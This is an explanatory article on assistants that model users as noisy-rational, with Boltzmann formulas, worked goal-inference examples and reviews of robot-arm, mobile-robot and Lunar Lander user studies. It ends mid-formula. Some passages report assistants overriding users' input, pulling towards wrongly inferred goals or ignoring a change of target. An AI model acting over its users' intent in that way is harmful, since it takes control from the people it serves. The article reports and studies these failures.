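# Assistants that assume noisy-rational users: what experiments with real people show

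## What it means to assume a noisy-rational user, and how such assistants are tested

Engineers who build machines to help people sometimes assume that the user is noisy-rational, meaning that the user usually picks the action that best serves their goal but sometimes errs at random and picks a worse one. Some robot arms that help people grasp things make this assumption, as do some software agents that play cooperative games with a human partner. The Boltzmann model expresses the assumption in an exact mathematical form that is convenient to compute with. To find out whether the assumption describes people well enough to help them, researchers have tested it and its alternatives on people steering robots, landing simulated spacecraft, weighing risks and playing video games.

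When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, the computer that drives the arm receives the joystick's position and perhaps a camera image, but not the person's goal. To do any of the work, the computer has to guess the goal from these inputs and choose a movement based on that guess. Guessing the goal requires a user model, a rule for how likely the person is to give each input if they have a particular goal, such as pushing left at a given moment if they want the mug. Goal inference uses this model to update the probability of each possible goal. Shared autonomy is control that combines the user's input with the machine's own actions.

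Theorists call this situation an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which in the joystick case is the object she wants. Both players start out knowing how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees the actual value. At every step, both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Both therefore gain when the robot learns θ, which gives the human a reason to make it easy to learn. A full solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

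Designers can program the robot but not the human, so they usually fix a model of the user and compute the robot's best response to it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, treat this as an ordinary planning problem with one hidden fact. The choice of user model matters a great deal because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had other goals.

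### The formula and where it came from

For a single choice, the Boltzmann model gives a person with goal g in situation s the following probability of taking action a:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

Q is the action's value, meaning the reward the person can expect from taking it and continuing from there, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to them. The number β is the rationality level. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to choose the action with the highest value. The odds between two actions equal exp(β × the difference in their values), so only differences in value matter, and the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is under the model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a β from one task means little in another. Many designers set β by hand, though *The Effect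 of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for estimating it from data.

The Boltzmann formula can be derived from an axiom of choice that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive score, and that people choose it with probability proportional to that score. If the score is an exponential function of reward, this gives the Boltzmann formula.

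An assistant often needs the probability of a whole course of action, a trajectory τ of states and actions, and here the model becomes

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ))

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a formula of this kind by another road. They had GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, over 100,000 miles in all, and wanted to recover what the drivers cared about. Many probability distributions over routes fit such data. They took the one that matched the drivers' average use of road types and turns while showing no further preference of any kind, and that distribution turns out to be exponential in reward.

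The two formulas can give the same route different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The trajectory formula gives each route a probability of one third. The single-choice formula, applied at each fork, gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. On 7,403 taxi trips held out for testing, the route predicted by the trajectory version shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route driven, compared with 77.3 per cent for the single-choice version and 72.4 per cent for a model in which drivers take the fastest road. The gain over the single-choice version is small, but the method could also infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which is goal inference in the sense used here.

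The Boltzmann model inherits a known weakness of Luce's axiom. If the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, adding near-copies of one option lowers the predicted probability of the other. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 80 people recruited online. One group saw a good path to the left of an obstacle and an equally good one to the right, and 47.5 per cent chose the left. Another group saw the same picture with two more paths on the right, both similar to the original right-hand path. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share choosing left would fall to 23 per cent. The actual share was 41 per cent, not significantly different from the 47.5 per cent predicted by a model that treats similar paths as nearly one option. This matters for robot arms, which move through a continuum of near-identical paths. However, the experiment used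 a very small task with a single choice, and it did not test whether an assistant would do harm.

Despite this, the model remains in use. Jeon, Milli and Dragan argued in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) that demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and other kinds of human feedback can all be modeled as Boltzmann choices from different sets of options. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann choice as the standard model of human decisions, including when language models learn from people's preferences between two answers. The same paper points out that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise, which leaves no room for bias.

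### A mug, a bowl and a mirrored control

Goal inference runs on Bayes' rule. The new probability of a goal is its old probability times the probability of the observed action under that goal, rescaled so that all the goals sum to one:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) · P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) · P(g′)

In a simple example, a mug is on the left of a table, a bowl is on the right, and the user can push left or right. The push that matches her goal has value 1, the other has value 0, and β is 2. The probability that she pushes left is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, if she wants the mug, and 0.12 if she wants the bowl. The assistant starts from even odds, so after one left push the probability that she wants the mug is 0.88. After two, the likelihoods are 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.776 for the mug and 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014 for the bowl, which raises the probability that she wants the mug to 0.98, enough for the arm to start reaching.

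If she wants the bowl but wrongly believes the control is mirrored, so that a left push will send the arm right, she will sensibly push left. Each push then makes the assistant more confident in the wrong object. It gives the mug a probability of 98 per cent after two pushes, 99.8 after three and 99.97 after four. A real user would see the arm heading the wrong way and might work out why, but she might also push left harder. The case is plausible. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a user's unfamiliarity with a robot arm's controls as a reason why the robot may infer the wrong goal.

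Another user also wants the bowl and understands the control, but slips at random 12 per cent of the time. Each slip multiplies the odds on the mug by e², about 7.4, and each correct push divides them by the same amount. In ten pushes she will average about nine to the right and one to the left, which makes the bowl overwhelmingly more likely. The chance that she starts with two slips and sends the assistant to the mug is 1.4 per cent, and a few more pushes would correct it. Random errors therefore average out, but a systematic error, which a person repeats in the same direction, does not, because the assistant counts each repetition as new evidence.

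Lowering β does not help much. At β = 0.5, the mirrored user's first two pushes raise the mug's probability only to 0.73, but further pushes bring it as close to 1 as before. At β = 0, the assistant ignores her pushes. No positive β makes a left push count as evidence for the bowl. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) make the same point about single choices in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. When a person reliably prefers the worse option, the closest the noisy-rational model can get to that behavior is giving all options equal probability.

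So inferring what a user wants can leave an assistant with a worse estimate than not inferring at all. In the example, the prior gave the bowl a 50 per cent chance, and two left pushes cut that to 2 per cent. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this can also happen outside contrived cases. They simulated people with a range of biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, and had a program infer what each one wanted. Treating a biased person as noisy-rational could do worse than sticking to the prior. When the program had the right model of the bias, some biased people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational ones did. The mirrored control helps show why a bias need not destroy information, because an assistant that knew of the user's belief would use the same two left pushes to raise the bowl's chance to 98 per cent. Chan and colleagues used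 simulated people, each with one bias that the experimenters had chosen and could write down, because real people mix their biases and nobody has independent access to what they really want.

Wrong assumptions about the user's options can cause the same reversal. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which choices a person had. In the extreme case, her choice is the worst for her true goal among the options the robot assumes she had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite goal.

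Hong and colleagues prove two results about how much error a user model can have before this happens. The first is that, for tasks with continuous actions, there is always a human policy arbitrarily close to the assumed one that still produces a large error in the inferred reward. They construct it by perturbing the policy at exactly the actions in the data, and people's mistakes are unlikely to follow that pattern. The second result requires a condition on how people's choices respond to reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less appealing as some reward rises, it must not become more appealing again as the reward rises further. Under that condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the real policy and the model, so improving the user model should steadily improve the inferred reward. For the mirrored user, the gap is so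 large that this bound guarantees little.

### The rivals

One alternative is to stop assuming and start recording. In behaviour cloning, developers collect examples of people doing the task and train a model by ordinary supervised learning to predict the next action. Such a learned user model will pick up systematic errors if they are in the recordings. It needs plenty of recordings, however, and from the right setting. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, list lengthy data collection and poor transfer to new environments as its main drawbacks. (Their own proposal keeps the Boltzmann form but couples a person's choices over time.)

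Cloning can also average over different kinds of users. Suppose a quarter of the recorded users thought the joystick was mirrored. A cloned model that uses only the current situation would then predict that a user who wants the bowl pushes left 31 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent under the Boltzmann model. That prediction is more accurate on average. But when a user who thinks the joystick is mirrored wants the bowl, two left pushes still raise the assistant's probability that she wants the mug to 0.83, and more left pushes raise it further. To do better, the model has to use her earlier behaviour to work out which kind of user she is.

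Belief-aware models represent the cause of a user's mistakes. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that a user acts nearly optimally given how she thinks the controls work, and estimates that belief from her play. Kwon and colleagues treat risk in a similar way, using a theory from behavioural economics in which people distort both probabilities and payoffs. Both approaches keep the Boltzmann formula and its noise but change the values that go into it.

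An assistant has difficulty telling a strange belief from a strange goal. In the mug-and-bowl case, a user who wants the mug and understands the control behaves exactly like one who wants the bowl but thinks left and right are swapped. If the assistant initially allows a 10 per cent chance that the user has this mistaken belief, two left pushes raise its probability that the user wants the mug to 0.89, and no number of pushes will raise it above 0.90. This limits the assistant's overconfidence but doesn't let it identify a user who wants the bowl. Reddy and colleagues address the problem by first observing the user on tasks whose goals they already know, and only then inferring goals.

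Another approach trains the assistant with many simulated partners instead of using an explicit user model. It grew out of the failures of self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play works very well in competitive games such as Go, but in cooperative games the agent tends to develop habits that only its copies share, and then it fails with unfamiliar partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, describe the usual remedy. Developers train a population of partners from different random starting points, keep both the early, unskilled versions and the finished ones, and then train the assistant to score well on average across all of them. They also vary the environments.

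Laidlaw and Dragan object that this yields no prediction of what a person will do and no way to infer what she wants. They also doubt that it is easy to make a population varied enough to resemble people but not so varied that cooperation becomes impossible. The first objection may not matter much for an assistant that only has to play well in a game with a known score, but it matters a good deal for the joystick.

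### Reading the experiments

Many tests of these assistants involve no people. Researchers train a human proxy on recordings of people, or prompt a language model to act as the user, and have the assistant work with that. Proxies are cheap, and researchers can run thousands of episodes with them. The worry is that such tests are circular, because an assistant built around a cloned user model has an advantage when it is tested with another cloned model.

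Zhang and colleagues tested their agent in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game that has become the standard testbed for this work. The agent came first both with a behaviour-cloned proxy and with 73 live players, so the two tests agreed on the winner. Language-model proxies have been less reliable. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave a customer-service agent 18 retail tasks, sorted into six levels by how often it succeeded with a simulated customer. The average success rates were close, at 50 per cent in simulation (by construction) and 45.2 per cent with people in the United States, but the rates within levels differed more. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of real customers on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated one, and with 39 per cent on tasks where the simulated rate was 60 per cent. Some of the first gap is probably an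 artefact of sorting tasks by five noisy runs, since tasks that scored zero by bad luck will look better on any retest. The second gap is harder to explain that way.

Proxies also differ from people in ways that scores don't show. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared 45 participants with simulated users in a cooking simulator. The simulated users matched most of the human behaviour measured but talked to the assistant far more often. People also change their behaviour as they play, which a proxy with a fixed policy cannot do. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), live Overcooked players gradually took over more of the deliveries from their AI partner while the team's results stayed flat.

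When live people do take part, how a difference between assistants can be interpreted depends on the study design. In a between-subjects study, such as the path experiment by Bobu and colleagues, each person sees only one condition. Nobody can carry a habit from one condition to the next, but chance differences between the groups add noise, so it takes many people to detect a real effect. In a within-subjects study, everyone tries every assistant. This cancels out differences in skill but introduces practice effects. If the unassisted round always comes first, some of the improvement in the assisted round is just learning. The usual safeguard is to shuffle the order, as Zhang and colleagues did for the six agents that each of their players met. *CooT* (2025), an Overcooked study in which 36 people knew their partners only by colour, also shuffled the order.

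What an experiment shows about the noisy-rational assumption depends on what the assistant was compared with. Reddy and colleagues compared their players with and without assistance. A win there shows that the assistance helps, but not that a noisy-rational assistant would have helped less. In live tests, *CooT* compared its agent with a behaviour-cloned agent and two agents from other training methods, so its rankings also provide little evidence about the assumption. The cleanest evidence comes from the few studies that change only the user model, as Kwon and colleagues did with their robot arm.

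An assistant can improve prediction, task performance or user satisfaction, and each needs its own measure. Prediction accuracy is the easiest to measure, often as cross-entropy, a score that penalizes confident wrong predictions most. Better prediction doesn't necessarily improve task performance. If the arm has to rise off the table before it can go to either object, a wrong guess during the first second does no harm, and a model can predict nearly every push correctly yet fail on the one that commits the arm to an object. Task performance can be measured directly, such as by soups delivered or seconds to finish. Satisfaction has to be measured separately because a person may dislike an assistant that raises the score by taking over. Zhang and colleagues counted points and asked their players about frustration and interference, while Kwon and colleagues recorded how efficiently people worked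 with each robot and which one they preferred. In both studies, people's opinions agreed with the performance measures.

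## A robot arm that guesses which object the user wants

The noisy-rational assumption has worked best when a robot arm helps a joystick user reach one of a few objects on a table, a task much like the one with the mug and the bowl.

Many assistants for this task use a method known as predict-then-blend. The assistant predicts the single most likely goal, works out its own movement towards that goal, and mixes this with the user's input:

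movement = α · (assistant's movement) + (1 − α) · (user's input)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the assistant's confidence. On a crowded table, the user's inputs may not show which object they want until the hand has nearly reached it, so the assistant does little until then. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) starts from the observation that the assistant can often help without knowing the goal. If all the objects are at the far end of the table, moving the hand forward brings it closer to every one of them.

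### From joystick input to movement

The method needs a cost for each goal, which plays the part of a negative reward. Javdani and colleagues wrote this cost by hand. Every moment that the hand is far from the object costs a constant amount, and once the hand is close, the cost shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. Let V_g(x) be the lowest total cost of getting from position x to goal g, and let Q_g(x, u) be the total cost if the user gives input u now and steers perfectly afterwards. The likelihood of the input is then

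P(u | x, g) ∝ exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

The exponent is minus the extra cost of this input compared with the best one, which is a push straight towards the object. This is the Boltzmann model with costs in place of values, and the scale of the costs acts as β. Strictly, the trajectory model of Ziebart and colleagues requires "soft" versions of V and Q that also account for the user's future errors. Those take too long to compute for an arm that moves continuously, so the plain versions approximate them.

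Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a belief, a probability b(g) for each object on the list. Only the user's inputs count as evidence. If the arm's own movement counted too, an assistant that first guessed the mug would move the arm towards it, treat that movement as evidence that the user wants the mug, and become more and more confident in its guess. The model also assumes that users steer as if no assistant were there, which is not quite how people behave.

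The assistant must then choose a movement without knowing the goal. Solving this problem exactly means planning for everything the user might do and everything the assistant might learn from it, which is intractable here. Hindsight optimisation makes it manageable by pretending that the true goal will come to light at the next step. Under that pretence, the expected cost of a movement a is a weighted average over the goals:

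Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

The assistant moves in the direction in which this average falls fastest, and recalculates 50 times a second. The estimate is too optimistic, because the assistant will not learn the goal so soon. As a result, the assistant never moves just to learn something, for instance to a spot where the user's next push would show whether they want the mug or the bowl. Javdani and colleagues considered this a small loss, since the user keeps supplying information anyway and would probably be annoyed by a robot that moved just to get more.

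To compute Q_g, they also assumed that the user would let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish alone. The noisy-rational model therefore affects only the belief. If the model is wrong, the arm may favour the wrong object, but it will still approach each object in the same way.

Suppose the mug and the bowl are both 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, the mug 30 centimetres to the left and the bowl 30 centimetres to the right. Far from the objects, the method pulls the hand towards each in proportion to its probability. When both are equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel and the hand moves straight ahead at 0.8 of the full assistance speed. One push to the left raises the mug's probability to 0.88, as in the earlier example, and adds a leftward speed of 0.46. A second push raises the leftward speed to 0.58, close to the 0.6 of a hand heading directly for the mug. The arm adds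 these movements to the user's own input. When the hand is exactly between the two objects, the pulls cancel completely, so the method gives no help until the user hints at which one they want.

### Faster, but not better liked

Javdani and colleagues tested the method on ten people who had experience in robotics but not with this system. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table. Participants steered the arm with two joysticks, one for the horizontal plane and one for height, and pressed a button to close the hand. Before the recorded trials, they practised without assistance and then tried both assistants. Each person then grasped every object once with hindsight optimisation and once with predict-then-blend. Half the group started with each method, and participants knew the two only as "method1" and "method2".

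People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks significantly less (p = 0.021). The savings were largest on the trials that had taken longest with blending. Some of that pattern would appear anyway, because a trial that happened to go slowly with blending will show a larger saving whatever the other method does. Failures were rare, with two for each method.

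In the survey, however, participants leaned towards blending, the slower method. They rated whether they would like to use each system on a scale from 1 to 7. Blending averaged 4.90 and hindsight optimisation 4.10. On a second scale, where 1 meant they preferred blending, 4 neither and 7 hindsight optimisation, they averaged 2.90. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that people preferred blending, although the second average is about two standard errors from neutral, which is a fairly strong hint for a group of ten. The study also does not support the prediction that people would prefer the faster method.

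They had noticed that it was faster. One participant said that with practice it saved a little time but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". People felt significantly more in control with blending, but rated the two methods more similarly on whether the robot did what they wanted.

Recordings of individual trials help to explain this. One person who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and gave only enough input to steer it to the right object. Another, who preferred blending, kept pushing against the robot's movements. Javdani and colleagues worked out what the assistant would have done if it had known that person's goal from the start, and found that the person's inputs would still have opposed it at times. The conflict therefore came partly from how the robot approached the object, which this user disliked despite finishing sooner with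 its help.

Either measure reveals little about the noisy-rational assumption, because both assistants used the same user model and inference and differed in how they acted on the resulting belief. The blending assistant based its confidence on the distance between the hand and the nearest grasp position, and gave no help beyond a set distance. This rule delayed its help, and a different one might have narrowed the gap between the two assistants.

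### When the help is worth the loss of control

Grasping a cup with two joysticks is fairly easy, which limits how much any assistant can help. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, repeated the comparison on a harder task. Participants used a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement and rotation at a time, so participants had to press a button to switch between three modes. In earlier interviews, people who own such arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

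The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: unaided steering, blending, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous robot that picked a bite itself. With hindsight optimisation, people succeeded more often, finished faster and used the joystick less than with blending or unaided steering, and eight people never had to switch modes. Blending was no better than unaided steering on success, time or mode switches, though it took slightly less joystick input.

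This time, people also liked hindsight optimisation more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control when using it. The timing of the help probably accounts for much of the difference. Turning the fork to point downwards was the hardest part of the task, and it came at the start and was the same for every bite. Hindsight optimisation could do it immediately, while the blending assistant took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold and helped only 31 per cent of the time. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me".

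So people seem to accept some loss of control when the robot takes over work they find difficult, and to resent it when they could easily have done the work themselves. The change in preferences could also be partly due to the participants, who were all roboticists in the first study and members of the general public in the second.

Full autonomy was faster still, but participants rated it lowest for control, and some complained that it ignored their choice of food. Its success rate was slightly, but not significantly, lower than that of hindsight optimisation. The camera sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite. People could correct for this when they shared control, but they had to work against the assistant, which kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot.

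In a third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot beside them stamped the tops. With hindsight optimisation, they spent less time waiting and less time with their hands too close to the robot's. Total completion times were mixed, partly because the predict-then-act robot could use a better motion planner once it had chosen a box.

Some of the dislike may come from not being able to see what the robot is doing. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) kept the assistance fixed for 25 participants and changed only how the robot used visuals or sound to convey its guess about their goal. Displaying the guess helped person and robot settle on a shared goal sooner. Trust depended on getting information suited to the task and did not require showing the robot's full belief.

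### Learning the tasks from the user

All of this requires a list of goals. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, replaced the list with recordings of what the user had done before. One neural network compresses the user's recent positions and inputs into a code that stands for the task. A second network uses the code and the arm's position to predict the user's next action, which the robot carries out as assistance. The two train together on past sessions, much as in behaviour cloning. A third network learns to tell real recordings from artificially distorted ones. If the current session resembles nothing in the recordings, this network returns control to the user.

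Ten people used the system. In the first part, they reached for a notepad or a roll of tape, and the robot knew both goals in advance. The researchers compared the learned assistant with a Bayesian one that used predict-then-blend, and found no significant difference in how much of the time people had to steer. This gives no sign that learning from recordings improves on the noisy-rational approach when the goals are known and the movements are simple, though a result from ten people doesn't prove the two are equal.

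In the second part, each participant reached for a cup nine times and opened a drawer nine times, two tasks the robot had not been trained on. The researchers retrained the assistant after every three attempts. After three to six repetitions, people needed to steer less than they did without help. One participant said that by the end the robot kept going in the right direction without any input. After learning the new tasks, the assistant could still help with the earlier notepad and tape tasks.

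The Bayesian assistant was not part of this second comparison because it could not represent the drawer. In a demonstration, it pulled towards the notepad beside the drawer until the person and the robot were stuck. The experiment therefore shows that the learned model could handle a wider range of tasks, but not that it inferred users' goals better on tasks both assistants could do.

### What keeps wrong guesses harmless

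Even a rough user model will usually find the right object when there are only three on a table. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested a much harder problem in *CASPER*. Their 13 participants drove a mobile robot through tasks of two to five steps, such as taking a jar of pasta from a shelf, carrying it to a table and pouring the pasta into a container. Each step offered several plausible choices. The CASPER system uses a vision-language model, a neural network that works with both images and text, to list the likely goals and pick one based on the user's recent movements. It asks the user to confirm before taking over.

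People completed 88.9 per cent of the tasks with CASPER, 76.4 per cent without assistance, and 45.0 per cent with an assistant based on Bayesian inference. The Bayesian assistant made people less successful than they were without help, even though CASPER told it the type of action and it had to infer only the object. In one case, a Bayesian assistant inferred that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener, because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan.

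The result counts against the noisy-rational model only indirectly. The Bayesian assistant in the user study used only the distance between gripper and objects, not the joystick inputs. Liu and colleagues tested a version with a Boltzmann model of the joystick inputs on recordings, without live users. On average, it was about as accurate as the distance-only version and less accurate than CASPER. Neither version included the knowledge that people don't pour pasta into sweetener. In principle, a Bayesian assistant could include that knowledge in its prior over goals and keep the same user model.

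Simple motion also helps. On an open table, nearly everyone moves roughly straight towards the object, so the hand-written cost function describes people reasonably well. It describes them less well when there are obstacles, because there are several good ways around them. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) had 26 people drive a simulated wheeled robot around obstacles with four arrow keys. They compared unaided driving, their own assistant, and a baseline called HO+APF.

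HO stands for hindsight optimisation and APF for artificial potential field, a standard technique that pushes a robot away from obstacles as if they repelled it. The baseline infers each goal's probability using the method of Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, then combines the user's command with a pull towards every goal, weighted by that goal's probability. The original method helps less near a target so that users can make the final adjustments, whereas the pull in HO+APF is equally strong at every distance.

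Only one of the 26 participants chose the baseline, HO+APF, as their favourite, while 19 chose Robot Trajectron V2. People described the baseline's help as "too present" and "too aggressive", and said that it sometimes disobeyed them or took a route they did not want. When someone drove through one possible goal on the way to another, the baseline treated the first goal as the destination and held the robot there. In narrow passages, its repelling force made the robot bounce from side to side. Its collision rate of 5.8 per cent was about the same as the 5.4 per cent for unaided driving, yet people felt much less safe with it. Three participants said they might have liked it best with more practice.

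These complaints resemble the ones about the robot arm ten years earlier, but not all of them stem from the noisy-rational assumption. The bouncing came from the obstacle avoidance, and the constant pull was a choice about how to assist. The misread stops probably came from the user model, which treats lingering near a goal as strong evidence of wanting it. That inference is sensible on a table where nobody has to pass through one object to reach another.

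Song and colleagues trained the winning assistant on about a million routes from a path-planning program rather than from people, because collecting that much data from participants was impractical. They then improved it with simulated practice. Nobody collided with anything while using it, but people failed to finish 2.7 per cent of the trials. In some of those, the assistant blocked a good way around an obstacle, apparently because the planner rarely took such routes.

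In the arm studies, too, each person was told or allowed to settle on one object before moving. An assistant that adds up evidence over time does well when the goal is fixed, but it can be slow to respond when the user changes their mind. Song and colleagues tested this with a monkey that steered the simulated robot through a brain implant. In trials where the target jumped partway through, the monkey succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time with assistance and 79.7 per cent without. The assistant had already assigned a high probability to the first target, so it overrode the monkey's late change of direction. People change their minds often enough that *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes a separate test scenario for indecisive users, who go back and forth between objects.

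What probably protects users most is that they can correct a wrong guess at once. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built this into their design. A language model looks at a description of the scene and keeps proposing new goals, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate. The user model, however, is still of the Boltzmann form:

P(u | x, g) ∝ exp(β · (sim(u, a_g) + 1))

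Here a_g is the movement the robot would make for goal g, and sim is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the user's input. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The value of an input therefore depends on how closely its direction matches that of the robot's movement.

The robot starts helping when one goal's probability exceeds 0.8, which makes this a form of predict-then-blend. The robot's movement then gets a weight of only 0.1, so the user can always overpower it. The system caps each goal's probability at 0.95. In the mug-and-bowl example, where each push changes the odds by a factor of 7.4, two pushes towards the bowl would make it the more likely goal even if the mug had reached the cap. Without the cap, undoing ten pushes to the left would take ten pushes to the right.

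Twelve people tried the system on a series of tabletop tasks. They succeeded about as often as with unaided steering and took about as long, but they spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven preferred it to the three alternatives, and one preferred unaided steering. CASPER, one of the alternatives, did worse here than in its own study, and users complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong predictions. Unlike the first hindsight-optimisation study, this one found no conflict between effort and preference, because the robot's input had so little weight that users had little to resist.

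Quick correction also depends on the user. Participants in the feeding and CASPER studies were able-bodied, but the people who most need these arms may find every extra push tiring. Users also need to know which way the joystick moves the robot before they can correct it. Participants in the grasping, feeding and tabletop studies practised unaided steering before the recorded trials, so a mistake like the one about the mirrored control was unlikely to last.

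## Lunar Lander players who misjudge the controls

Before the recorded trials began, the people who used the robot arms had learned which way the joystick moved the hand. But people who play the video game Lunar Lander keep crashing even after practice. Reddy and colleagues suspected that the players crash because they have a mistaken belief about the game's physics. If so, they are real counterparts of the user who thinks the control is mirrored.

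The player has to land a small spacecraft between two flags. Side thrusters steer it left or right and a main engine slows its fall. At any moment the player can steer left, right or neither, with the main engine on or off, which makes six possible actions. The craft keeps its momentum and tips over easily. Players seemed to the researchers to be underestimating gravity, because they kept hitting the ground too fast. The hypothesis is that such players act almost optimally for the physics they believe in, which differs from the game's physics. A well-known psychology experiment from 1981 lends this some support. It found that people's judgements about moving objects were closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, and tended to leave out inertia.

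### Working out what a player believes

The probability P(a | s) that the player takes action a in state s still follows the Boltzmann formula, with β fixed at 1, but the values in it depend on what the player expects to happen. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability, in the player's mind, that action a in state s leads to state s′ a moment later. Then

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], with s′ drawn from T

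V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. It sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the player thinks the action leads. V is a smoothed maximum over the actions, which allows for the player's own noise later on. (These are the "soft" values that took too long to compute for the robot arm.)

Goal inference normally means estimating the reward while treating the physics as known. Reddy and colleagues instead gave people tasks with a known reward, so that only their beliefs about the physics, T, were unknown, and searched for the T that made the recorded actions most probable. They call the method inverse soft Q-learning.

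In an example with invented numbers, a player lets the craft fall a little longer before firing the main engine. Under the real physics, waiting is worth 3 less than firing, so the model gives it a probability of 0.05. In a slower version of the game, where there is still plenty of time, waiting is worth 1 more than firing and has a probability of 0.73. That choice favours the explanation that the player has the slower game in mind by about 15 to 1, and a second one like it raises the odds to about 240 to 1. A model that assumed the player knew the real physics would have to treat every late burn as a random mistake.

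The obvious way to run this search is to take each candidate T, solve the whole game under it, and check how well the resulting Q predicts the player. That is slow. Instead, the method adjusts Q and T together and treats the soft Bellman equation as a constraint that ties them to each other. Writing δ(s, a) for the gap between the two sides of the equation, it minimises

Σ −log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ(s, a)²

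The first sum is small when Q predicts the recorded actions well. The second is small when Q is the value that follows from T, and ρ sets the weight of this second sum. The craft can be in infinitely many states, so the method checks the equation only at a sample of them, collected by playing the game with random actions. One conference reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues called the second sum a second loss term, not a constraint, and thought it rather optimistic to assume that the gap can be closed completely.

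If everyone in the recordings was trying to reach the same spot, assuming that players believe every button leads there would fit the data perfectly, even though it is wrong. Recording several tasks rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs must then account for play towards different places. In Lunar Lander, the tasks were nine landing sites.

The researchers first tried the method on simulated users whose false beliefs they had chosen. One steered a point across a plane as if inertia did not exist, and kept overshooting the target or flying out of bounds. The method recovered exactly that belief. Another moved around a grid with scrambled buttons, and the method unscrambled them more accurately the more tasks it had seen. It worked much better when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it changed from place to place.

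The grid experiments also included the comparison most relevant here, although it tested reward learning rather than assistance. A standard noisy-rational method, which assumed that the simulated user knew what the buttons did, learned the wrong rewards. The same method learned accurate rewards when it used the fitted beliefs instead. A third method, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, was more accurate than the first but less accurate than the second. Because the simulated users were built to satisfy the algorithm's assumption, these results show that the algorithm works when the assumption is true, but not that it is true of people.

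Human players gave only five demonstrations per landing site, compared with 1,000 per task in the grid tests. With so little data, the researchers had to keep the search narrow. Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, set the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random settings of these numbers and looked for the mixture that best explained how people played. This method could therefore find that a player believed the engines were weaker or the game slower than they really were, but probably not that a player believed the thrusters were swapped.

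### From a button press to its intended effect

Once the assistant has an estimate of the player's beliefs, it uses a matching rule that Reddy and colleagues call internal-to-real dynamics transfer. If the player presses aʰ in state s, the assistant carries out the action

a = argmin D(T(s′ | s, aʰ) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

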